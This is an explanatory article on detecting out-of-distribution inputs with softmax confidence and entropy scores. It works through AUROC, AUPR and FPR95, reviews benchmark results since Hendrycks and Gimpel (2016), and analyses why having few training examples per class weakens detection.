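# Out-of-distribution detection from softmax confidence and entropy when each class has few training examples

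## The two scores and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. A classifier with K classes assigns every input to one of them, because it has no output for "none of these". *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions and then, in a clinic, receives a picture of another skin condition or of skin with no lesion. The model will still label the picture as one of the lesions it was trained on. An OOD detector is an extra step that decides whether to rely on the classifier's answer, and the detectors that need the least computation use only the class probabilities that the classifier has already computed.

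Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). For image classifiers, an image usually counts as ID if it belongs to one of the classifier's classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs about forty detection methods on common data, uses the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10 as an example. Airplanes, birds and trucks are ID, while apples and mountains are OOD. A blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier that has "dog" among its classes.

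The training sets in that benchmark hold hundreds or thousands of labelled images of each class, but a classifier for a rare disease may have only five. Whether the low-compute detectors still work with so few images depends on what they calculate and how researchers measure success.

### From logits to a decision

For each input the network produces one unnormalised number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to one:

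$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Only the differences between logits matter, so 13, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 doubles those differences, which leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability to 0.980. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute softmax's tendency to produce high confidence to its use of the fast-growing exponential function, since a small addition to the logits can change the output substantially.

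Their detector, which did well above chance on most of their image and text tasks, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

It runs from 1/K, when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, to 1. A low value marks the input as OOD. The other score is the predictive entropy, which takes in all K probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

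With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats and ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes are equally likely. High entropy marks the input as OOD. The score is called softmax entropy when the probabilities come from a single network, and averaged predictive entropy when they are first averaged over many networks or weight samples.

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, a function S(x) measures how OOD an input looks. The detector flags the input if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ and accepts it otherwise. S(x) is either the entropy H or the negative of the MSP.

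Both scores measure closeness to a boundary between known classes, not distance from the training data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) derives where an OOD input must land in the network's last layer to be detected. If the threshold accepts 95% of the training distribution, the input must fall closer to a decision boundary than roughly 95% of the training data. An input that lands far from every training example but deep inside one class's region gets a high MSP, so the detector misses it.

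### Where MSP and entropy disagree

With two classes, the choice of score does not change the ranking. If the MSP is m, the other class has probability 1 − m, and the entropy is −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m). Its slope in m is log((1 − m)/m), which is negative for every m above one half. A higher MSP therefore always means a lower entropy, and any threshold on one score has an equivalent threshold on the other.

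A third class breaks the link. Take two inputs with these predicted probabilities:

| Predicted probabilities | MSP | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The second input looks more in-distribution by MSP, but the first does by entropy, because it has zero probability on one class and all of it split between the other two. (A softmax output is never exactly zero, but using a tiny probability instead changes almost nothing.) A detector that flags any MSP below 0.58 rejects the first input and accepts the second, while one that flags any entropy above 0.8 nats does the reverse.

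MSP and entropy can disagree more as the number of classes grows. With the MSP fixed at 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 nats for any K if the remaining 0.4 falls on one other class. If it is spread evenly over all the other classes, the entropy is 0.95 nats for three classes and 2.51 for a hundred. The MSP is the same in all these cases, so only entropy can distinguish them. Whether that helps depends on which pattern the OOD inputs produce. An unknown animal that resembles two known ones will look like the first row of the table, where entropy is the weaker indicator.

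In practice the two scores usually give similar detection results. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution. This divergence equals log K minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and its detection results correlated highly with those of MSP.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, where OOD inputs are rare, a detector that never flags anything will still be highly accurate. Researchers therefore report measures based on the ranking of scores. The main one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it is the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection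 on Graphs*, a 2025 survey, specifies that ties count as half.

Suppose a classifier gives four ID inputs MSPs of 0.98, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.52, and four OOD inputs MSPs of 0.88, 0.50, 0.41 and 0.35. Pairing each ID input with each OOD input gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The ID inputs at 0.98 and 0.91 score higher than all four OOD inputs, and those at 0.74 and 0.52 score higher than all but the one at 0.88. The ID input therefore has the higher MSP in 8 + 6 = 14 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which 80–90% is good and anything under 60% is a failure.

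AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all eight scores were squeezed between 0.990 and 0.999 in the same order, AUROC would stay at 87.5%, but misplacing the threshold by a few thousandths would then ruin the detector's performance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise AUROC for this and propose an additional measure, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds and so penalises scores that lie close together.

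The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on which class is treated as positive. With ID as positive, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive example. For the eight scores above, the precisions at the four ID inputs are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, so the AUPR is 88.8%. With OOD as positive, it is 91.7%.

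AUPR also depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. Repeating each OOD score ten times, which gives forty OOD inputs and four ID inputs, leaves the AUROC unchanged but lowers the AUPR to 62.9% with ID as positive and raises it to 98.8% with OOD as positive. An AUPR therefore means little without the share of positives, and AUPRs from test sets with different mixes are not comparable.

FPR95 sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and reports the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, so lower is better. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, compute it from entropy with the sign reversed, placing the threshold at the 5th percentile of the ID scores. The example has only four ID inputs, too few for a percentile, so the detector has to accept all four. The threshold drops to 0.52, one of the four OOD inputs passes, and FPR95 is 25%. This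 number depends almost entirely on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the ID input at 0.52 had scored 0.45, the threshold would have dropped to 0.45 and FPR95 would have doubled to 50%, while AUROC would have lost only one pair in sixteen.

Some papers treat OOD as the positive class, which changes what FPR95 measures. It is then the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, which in the example is 50% instead of 25%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of recent methods, describes the version with ID as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) as precedent, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the same paper among those that treat ID as positive. Both readings have some basis, since that paper reported AUPR with each class as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging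 benchmarks, treats OOD as positive but describes FPR95 at the point where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly, which is the convention with ID as positive. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

Which score is better can also depend on whether detection is measured by AUROC or FPR95. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) compared MSP and entropy on classifiers for the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, using four OOD datasets. On Swin, a transformer network, entropy raised the average AUROC from 87.6% to 89.6% and cut FPR95 from 43.4% to 34.4%. On BiT, a convolutional network, it raised AUROC from 77.0% to 78.6% but worsened FPR95 from 78.7% to 80.9%. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) compared the scores on many networks at eleven levels of difficulty, choosing the OOD classes separately for entropy so that the test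 didn't favour it. The median network did better with entropy at most levels but worse at three of the harder ones. Entropy has a slight edge, so a gap of a point or two between studies that used different scores may come from the scores alone.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

A detection result also depends on which OOD inputs the researchers chose. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs clearly do not. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives a standard example of each. The near-OOD pair is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset of small colour photographs in a hundred other classes, and the far-OOD pair is CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The paper adds a harder case, in which ID and OOD images may show the same face with different expressions.

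Benchmarks define near-OOD and far-OOD somewhat differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses "near" when only the classes change and "far" when the images also look obviously different. *MultiOOD* (2024) builds near-OOD by splitting the classes of one dataset in two, and far-OOD by bringing in other datasets. Little is clearly unrelated to ImageNet's thousand classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect, which makes near-OOD harder by construction.

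When OOD datasets are grouped into near and far by their content, far-OOD data is not always easier to detect. In the same benchmark, MSP reached an AUROC of 88.0% on near-OOD and 90.7% on far-OOD data with a CIFAR-10 classifier, but 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD data with a CIFAR-100 classifier.

### Examples per class and the three uses of data

Let n be the number of labelled training examples per class. With K classes of equal size, the training set has N = nK examples. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, so n is 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. The drop in MSP's AUROC from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 does not isolate the effect of n, because the number of classes also changes. A clean comparison keeps the same classes and reduces the number of examples in each. Pretraining also makes n harder to interpret, because a network pretrained on millions of other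 images may have n = 5 for its current classes but have learned little of what it can do from those examples.

"Few examples" can also refer to the data used to train the classifier, to fit the detector if it has parameters of its own, or to set the threshold. These are separate sets of data, and an experiment can limit any of them without limiting the others.

MSP and entropy require no fitting. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of methods, both use only the predicted probabilities, with no access to the training data. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, so it needs those averages and a covariance matrix estimated from training examples. Pearce and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features for a similar purpose. Small samples directly harm such detectors. BiT has 2,048 features, so with ten classes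 and five examples of each, the 50 examples give a pooled covariance matrix of rank 40 at most. This matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined without some modification. If the classifier itself learned from thousands of images per class and only the detector has few examples, MSP and entropy do not change. They get worse when the classifier has less training data, since the probabilities then come from a different and usually worse network.

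A deployed detector also needs a threshold, and there may again be too little data to set it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a deployed system must use one threshold for all OOD inputs, set from ID data or from a separate OOD validation set. They tested ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before taking the MSP, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and 50.9% of images from SVHN, which shows house numbers. A threshold set with CIFAR-100 as the OOD validation set accepted only 17.0% of SVHN images, but also rejected 19.6% of ID images.

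The ID examples used to set a threshold should be ones the classifier did not train on, so when n is small, holding them out leaves even fewer for training. With ten classes of ten labelled examples each, holding out two per class leaves eight per class for training and gives 20 scores for setting the threshold. A threshold at the lowest of the 20 rejects just under 5% of future ID inputs on average, but the true share lies between 0.1% and 17% in 95% of repeated draws of the 20 examples. With 1,000 held-out scores, as many as Zhang and colleagues reserve for validation on CIFAR-10, and the threshold at the 50th lowest, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%. AUROC shows none of this sampling error because it uses no threshold. A published FPR95 shows little of it when the 95% point comes from thousands of ID test scores, which a user with ten examples per class does not have.

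## The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, and how much data it had

MSP became the standard baseline for OOD detection through a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. Researchers already knew that softmax probabilities are unreliable measures of confidence, because a network can give a wrong answer a probability close to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether MSP could still rank inputs well enough to help predict which test examples a classifier gets wrong and which examples come from a different distribution than the training data. Correctly classified examples tended to have a higher MSP than both misclassified and OOD examples.

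Most of the classifiers had hundreds or thousands of training examples per class, and Hendrycks and Gimpel never varied that number on the same task. Their results therefore show how well MSP works with plenty of data, but not how quickly it gets worse with less.

### Images, text and speech

The MNIST digit classifier was a fully connected network with three layers of 256 neurons. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers were wide residual networks, which are convolutional and much deeper. The OOD images for the CIFAR classifiers were random noise and photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. MSP separated CIFAR-10 from SUN with an AUROC of 95%, and CIFAR-100 from SUN with 91%. For MNIST, the AUROC was 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets. The lowest AUROC on images was 85%, for MNIST against notMNIST, which consists of letters in printed typefaces.

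Gaussian noise gave the clearest evidence that a high MSP does not mean the network has recognised anything. The MNIST classifier gave noise images a mean MSP of 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually scored even higher. AUROC therefore depends on the ID scores as well as the noise scores. Both CIFAR classifiers gave Gaussian noise a mean MSP of 77%, but the AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100, probably because the CIFAR-100 classifier gave its own test images lower MSPs, so fewer of them scored above the noise. These results apply fairly well to entropy too, since the paper's entropy-like score closely tracked MSP.

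For text, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset. MSP separated those reviews from customer product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. For topic classification, they left some subjects out of training and used them as OOD data, which is closer to the near-OOD case. The AUROC was 75% with 15 newsgroups for training and 5 left out, and 95% with 40 Reuters news subjects for training and 12 left out.

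The weakest result came from a network that labels each word of a Wall Street Journal article with its part of speech. MSP separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, and from words in weblogs with only 61%. The weblogs were close in style to the newspaper, and the detector scored each word separately, which made an ordinary noun in a blog post hard to distinguish from one in a newspaper.

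In the speech experiments, which used a collection of recordings called TIMIT, MSP's ability to detect OOD recordings depended greatly on the network. When the OOD recordings had car noise in the background, MSP had an AUROC of 98% with a recurrent network that recognised speech sounds, but only 70% with a fully connected network. The fully connected network misclassified 29.7% of the short frames of clean speech and 30.4% of the distorted ones, so the background noises hardly affected its accuracy. MSP picks out inputs that are hard to classify, so it can miss a change in the input that barely affects the classifier's decisions.

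Hendrycks and Gimpel also improved on the baseline by adding a decoder to reconstruct the input and training a small extra network to distinguish clean examples from artificially distorted ones. On the fully connected speech network, this raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%.

### Examples per class in each experiment

The table lists the main AUROCs with the number of classes K and the number of examples per class n. The newsgroup and Reuters counts include test documents, so the training sets were smaller. The Wall Street Journal figure assumes a total of about a million words, 90% of them used for training.

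| ID data | OOD data | K | n | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | notMNIST | 10 | about 6,000 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 10 | 5,000 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 100 | 500 | 91% |
| IMDB film reviews | product reviews | 2 | about 10,000 | 95% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 15 | under 1,000 | 75% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | 40 | about 175 on average | 95% |
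| Wall Street Journal | tweets | 45 | about 20,000 words on average | 80% |
| Wall Street Journal | weblogs | 45 | about 20,000 words on average | 61% |

AUROC does not rise with n in this table. The newspaper tagger had the most examples per class and the lowest AUROC, while the Reuters classifier had the fewest and its AUROC matched CIFAR-10's. n may still matter, because the rows also differ in the kind of data, the network and the difficulty of the OOD inputs. The difficulty of the OOD inputs can outweigh the other differences. With the same training data, the newspaper tagger's AUROC differs by 19 points between tweets and weblogs.

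The Reuters result comes closest to a test with few examples per class. The full dataset has 52 subjects, and the smallest has only three stories. Eight of the subjects, which also form a separate dataset called Reuters 8, account for nearly 8,000 of the slightly more than 9,000 stories, so the other 44 average about 30 each.

An AUROC of 95% is still weak evidence of how well MSP works on those small subjects. The paper does not name the 12 subjects left out of training, so the one with three stories may have been OOD data. If it was in the training set, at most one or two of its stories could have been used for testing, and their scores would have barely changed an AUROC computed mainly from the large subjects. MSP could have failed on every subject with a handful of stories without visibly lowering the AUROC.

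Hendrycks and Gimpel mention small training sets once, when they say they chose IMDB partly to see whether a classifier with "a relatively small dataset" still gives informative probabilities. They set aside 5,000 of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews to decide when to stop training. That left about 10,000 reviews for each of the two classes, twice as many examples per class as in CIFAR-10. They also trained a part-of-speech tagger on 1,000 tweets, but used it only to detect classification errors, where MSP reached an AUROC of 89%. For OOD detection they used the tagger trained on newspaper text.

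### Why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 cannot settle the question

With the same network design, the AUROC is four points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 when the out-of-distribution images are scenes, and nine points lower when they are Gaussian noise. The smaller n is not necessarily the cause, because having more classes can harm MSP even when n stays the same.

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) measured how the number of ImageNet classes affects OOD detection. They picked between 50 and 1,000 classes at random and always took 700 training images from each. As OOD data they used plants, two collections of natural scenes, and textures. MSP's average FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000, even though the training set grew from 35,000 to 700,000 images.

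One explanation is that a large set of classes contains many that look alike. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, attribute this explanation to a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and other co-authors. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a terrier a probability of 0.3 for each of three terrier breeds. The total probability for terriers is 0.9, but the MSP is only 0.3, so the photograph looks OOD. A classifier with a single class for all terriers would give it an MSP of 0.9. More training images might help the network tell the breeds apart, but the problem comes from how finely the classes divide the images and can arise at any n.

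Huang and Li also ran a version with the total fixed at 35,000 images, so n fell from 700 to 35 as the number of classes rose from 50 to 1,000. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in the same two ways. Against the plant images, MSP's FPR95 rose by 56.7 points, compared with 42.3 points, about three quarters as much, when n stayed at 700. Both versions start from 50 classes with 700 images each, so the extra 14.4 points are a rough estimate of the effect of cutting n from 700 to 35 with 1,000 classes.

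This estimate probably understates how much the reduced data would hurt a network trained on it from scratch. In their main experiments, Huang and Li retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on all of ImageNet-1k. If they did the same here, the internal features were learned from about 1,280 images per class, and only the last layer was limited to 35.

MSP's AUROC can differ more between two datasets with the same K and n than it does between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pearce and colleagues trained the same type of network on each of five image datasets, using the other four as OOD data. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, each have ten classes with about 6,000 training images per class. MSP's average AUROC was 96.3% for MNIST and 87.4% for Fashion-MNIST, a gap of 8.9 points, compared with 6.8 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A 6.8-point gap between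 two datasets is therefore weak evidence about the effect of n.

### Which ID examples count

Hendrycks and Gimpel's general method uses only the test examples that the classifier labels correctly as ID data, but their description of the image experiments includes all test examples. The numbers in the paper fit the first description better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 10,000 test images, so if all of them were included, the ID share of the mixed test set should be the same for both when the OOD data is the same. However, the ID share was 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, and 33% and 27% with the scenes. The CIFAR-100 classifier made more errors, and leaving those out would lower its ID share.

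Leaving out misclassified test images matters more as accuracy falls. They make up 1.7% of the test images for MNIST, 5.0% for CIFAR-10 and 20.7% for CIFAR-100. A classifier trained on five examples per class might get half of its test images wrong, and leaving those out would halve the set of ID inputs. Misclassified images usually have a low MSP, so leaving them out tends to raise the AUROC.

Researchers still differ on this point. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compare OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs, so that classification errors do not affect the OOD result, and they test error detection separately. A deployed detector cannot exclude misclassified inputs, because it has no way to identify them.

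### MSP with full training data in 2025 and 2026

The standard benchmarks still use complete training sets. *AOE* (2026), which proposes a new training method, lists the same MSP results on the CIFAR datasets as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023.

The AUROCs are at most 90.7% for CIFAR-10 and 80.3% for CIFAR-100, well below the 95% and 91% of 2016. The classifiers are not much worse, with accuracies in *AOE* of 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.0% and 79.3% in the 2016 paper. The tests are harder now, and if Hendrycks and Gimpel did leave out misclassified images, that also raised their AUROCs, especially for CIFAR-100.

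On ImageNet-1k, MSP's rank among detectors depends on the network. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested a large set of detectors on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives the AUROCs of MSP and four alternatives. The maximum logit detector uses the largest logit without applying the softmax. GEN is a generalised entropy computed only from the predicted probabilities. ASH removes some of the network's internal activations and rescales the rest. MDS++ is the Mahalanobis detector with all feature vectors first scaled to the same length.

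| Detector | ResNet-50 near / far | ViT-B/16 near / far | Swin-T near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 / 89.6 | 68.3 / 83.5 | 75.7 / 84.8 |
| GEN | 76.9 / 89.8 | 76.3 / 91.4 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 46.5 / 44.6 |
| MDS++ | 74.7 / 95.1 | 79.9 / 93.3 | 78.9 / 93.7 |

On ResNet-50, ASH beats MSP by more than ten points of AUROC on far-OOD data but by only about two on near-OOD data. On the transformers, ASH is close to chance, and the maximum logit does worse than MSP. MSP is never the best method, but its AUROC varies across the networks by only about three points on near-OOD data and about one on far-OOD data. GEN's AUROC is nearly as steady and is higher than MSP's in every column. Since GEN needs no more information than MSP, a user with a fully trained ImageNet classifier has little reason to prefer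 MSP except simplicity.

Newer detectors also gain most on the OOD datasets where the task was already easier. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares MSP with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. ReAct raises the AUROC from 88.4% to 96.3% on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set, but only from 72.1% to 73.0% on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set. Averaged over all five OOD datasets, MSP reaches 81.6% and ReAct 87.2%. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before computing MSP, alone raises the average to 83.4%.

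The published figures are fairly reproducible. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reimplements several detectors and compares six of them with the OpenOOD v1.5 results on the same ResNet-50. Four agreed to within 0.02 points of AUROC on near-OOD data. On far-OOD data the new figures were between 0.13 and 1.30 points lower, probably because the OOD image sets differed slightly. The gap of several points between MSP and the best detectors on far-OOD data is therefore too large to come from differences in implementation, but a near-OOD lead of one point over MSP may not hold with other images.

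Near-OOD detection remains difficult for newer methods. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from images in the ImageNet-1k validation set, tests 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and no combination has an FPR95 below 64.4%.

MSP has remained more competitive at detecting classification errors, the 2016 paper's other task, than at detecting OOD inputs. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier tested a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and similar datasets. MSP and other scores based on the class probabilities performed best at finding misclassified ID images. For the convolutional network, scores that use distances or directions among its internal features performed best on more distant OOD data.

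## How few examples bring ID and OOD scores together

MSP detects OOD inputs only if new ID inputs usually get higher scores than OOD inputs. A classifier with few training examples per class tends to be less confident about new ID inputs and to misclassify more of them, but its confidence on OOD inputs need not drop by the same amount. The two sets of scores then overlap more, and the AUROC falls towards 50%. Some of this explanation follows from simple mathematics, some is supported by measurements, and some is still conjecture.

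### A perfect fit to a handful of examples

Classifiers usually train by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an example of class y is −log p<sub>y</sub>. Written with logits, it is

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Big)$$

Once the network classifies a training example correctly, every difference z<sub>y</sub> − z<sub>j</sub> is positive, so scaling up all the logits by the same factor reduces the loss. With logits of 3, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is 0.170. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.021, and tripling them reduces it to 0.003. If the network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits can always reduce the total loss further, so the logits keep growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops them.

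A misclassified training example slows the growth of the logits, because larger logits increase its loss. When there are few training examples, the network often classifies all of them correctly. For example, a network might have ten classes with five examples each and a last layer that receives 512 features. If the 50 feature vectors are linearly independent, the last-layer weights can be set to produce any logits for all 50 examples, even logits that match randomly shuffled labels. The last layer can therefore fit the training set perfectly whatever the earlier layers have learned. With 50,000 training images, the last layer can't do this alone, but large networks often come close to a perfect fit by adjusting their earlier layers too.

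Large logits alone do little harm to detection. With two classes, doubling all the logits leaves the order of the MSPs unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. The order is lost only if the logits grow so large that many MSPs round to exactly 1, which happens in 32-bit arithmetic when the two logits differ by about 17. Pearce and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the logits by ten before computing the entropy. The AUROC didn't change for networks trained from scratch and rose by 0.3 points on average for pretrained ones. The networks trained from scratch had at least 500 images per class, so rounding could still matter more with five per class.

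A more serious problem is that a perfect fit to few examples is weak evidence that the network has learned the right features. Suppose a feature is on or off with equal probability, regardless of class. It perfectly separates two classes of n examples each with probability 2<sup>1−2n</sup>, which is 1 in 512 for n = 5. Out of 10,000 independent features like this, about 20 would separate the classes perfectly. With n = 50 the probability is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, so almost certainly none would. A network that relies on such accidental features can have a training loss close to zero, but the features are useless on new images, whether ID or OOD. This calculation shows only that accidental features become available when n is small, not how much real networks use them.

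### New ID inputs become less familiar

A small training set also covers less of the variety within each class. For one continuous feature chosen before looking at the data, the values of a new ID example and the n training examples of its class are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. The new example therefore falls outside the training examples' range with probability 2/(n + 1), which is one third for n = 5 and 0.04% for n = 5,000. With ten independent features, the chance of falling outside the range on at least one is 98% for n = 5 and 0.4% for n = 5,000.

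With five examples per class, almost every new ID input is unusual in some way, so being unusual is no longer a good sign that an input is OOD. The distance to the nearest training example also grows, but more slowly when the data vary in many directions. For data spread evenly over d dimensions, that distance is roughly proportional to n<sup>−1/d</sup>. Cutting n from 5,000 to 5 makes the distance about 32 times as large for d = 2 but only about twice as large for d = 10.

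Training makes the logit differences large on the training examples, but a new ID input shares only some of the features that produce them. Its logit differences are often smaller, which lowers its MSP, and sometimes the wrong class gets the highest logit. The training examples can still have an MSP close to 1, so the comparison with OOD scores must use held-out ID examples.

### No training signal for OOD inputs

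The cross-entropy loss is a sum over training examples, which include no OOD inputs. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss even if one gives an OOD image an MSP of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.99. Any low confidence on OOD inputs is a side effect of how the network learned to separate the training classes.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained image classifiers to have low confidence far from the training data while keeping their test error about the same. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that covering everything outside the training distribution would take too many samples, so the method also looks for the worst case near each sample.

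Misclassified training examples can partly replace OOD examples, but a network that fits its training set perfectly misclassifies none of them. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, tested AbeT, a detector that depends on these errors. Its network learns a temperature for each input, which reduces the training loss by lowering confidence where the prediction is wrong. With MNIST as ID data and photographs of textures as OOD data, the AUROC was 95.5% after three passes through the training set, when training accuracy was 88.3%. After eight passes, training accuracy had risen to 98.2% and the AUROC had dropped to 7.9%. AbeT would also lack the errors it needs if its network fit five examples per class perfectly, although the experiment didn't vary n and AbeT is more exposed to this problem than MSP.

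Confidence on OOD inputs may also fall when n falls, because a network with poor features can assign low confidence to every input. If all scores fell but kept their order, the AUROC would not change. The arguments above are reasons to expect ID scores to fall more, but only experiments that vary n can show whether they do and by how much.

### Variation between training samples and random seeds

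Two classifiers trained for the same task can differ because they were trained on different examples or because different random seeds gave them different initial weights. The variation due to training examples grows as n, the number of examples per class, falls. If a feature has standard deviation σ within a class, its average over n examples has standard deviation σ/√n, which is 0.45σ for n = 5 and 0.014σ for n = 5,000. With five examples, swapping one image replaces a fifth of the class's training data and can noticeably move the boundary between classes.

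This variation can also lower the AUROC of each individual classifier. If ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, the AUROC is 92%. If a training run then adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 to every score, the means stay 2 apart but the AUROC falls to 84%. Real errors are neither normal nor independent, but the example shows how unstable training can reduce detection even if each input's average score across runs stays the same.

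The AUROC varies between runs even with full training sets. Pearce and colleagues reported standard errors of 0.5 to 1.1 points for MSP over five runs, or standard deviations of about 1.1 to 2.5 points between runs. With few examples, the choice of training images adds to this variation. If the standard deviation were 5 points and researchers tested each of two detectors on five separate training sets, the difference between their average AUROCs would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 50 training sets per detector, or fewer if researchers tested both detectors on the same classifiers. A result from a single small training set is therefore weak evidence for either detector.

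### How classification errors enter the AUROC

The AUROC of MSP combines its performance on two groups of ID examples. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on ID test data. Let A(correct) be the AUROC for correctly classified ID examples against OOD examples, and A(wrong) the AUROC for misclassified ID examples against the same OOD examples. A random ID example belongs to the first group with probability a and to the second with probability 1 − a. The chance that it scores higher than a random OOD example is therefore

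$$\text{AUROC} = a \times A(\text{correct}) + (1-a) \times A(\text{wrong})$$

The equation is exact even for a finite test set because every ID example is paired with the same number of OOD examples. It holds for any score, including MSP and entropy.

In an invented example, A(correct) is 0.95 and A(wrong) is 0.55. At 95% accuracy, the AUROC is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.93. If accuracy falls to 70% and nothing else changes, the AUROC falls to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.83. A researcher who left the misclassified examples out of the ID data would report 0.95 in both cases.

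In practice A(correct) and A(wrong) will usually change too. If a′, A′(correct) and A′(wrong) are the values after the training set shrinks, the total change in AUROC is

$$(a'-a)\,[A(\text{correct})-A(\text{wrong})] + a'\,[A'(\text{correct})-A(\text{correct})] + (1-a')\,[A'(\text{wrong})-A(\text{wrong})]$$

If A(correct) also falls from 0.95 to 0.90 in the example, the AUROC ends at 0.795 instead of 0.83. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.10 of the total loss of 0.135, and weaker detection among correctly classified examples accounts for the other 0.035.

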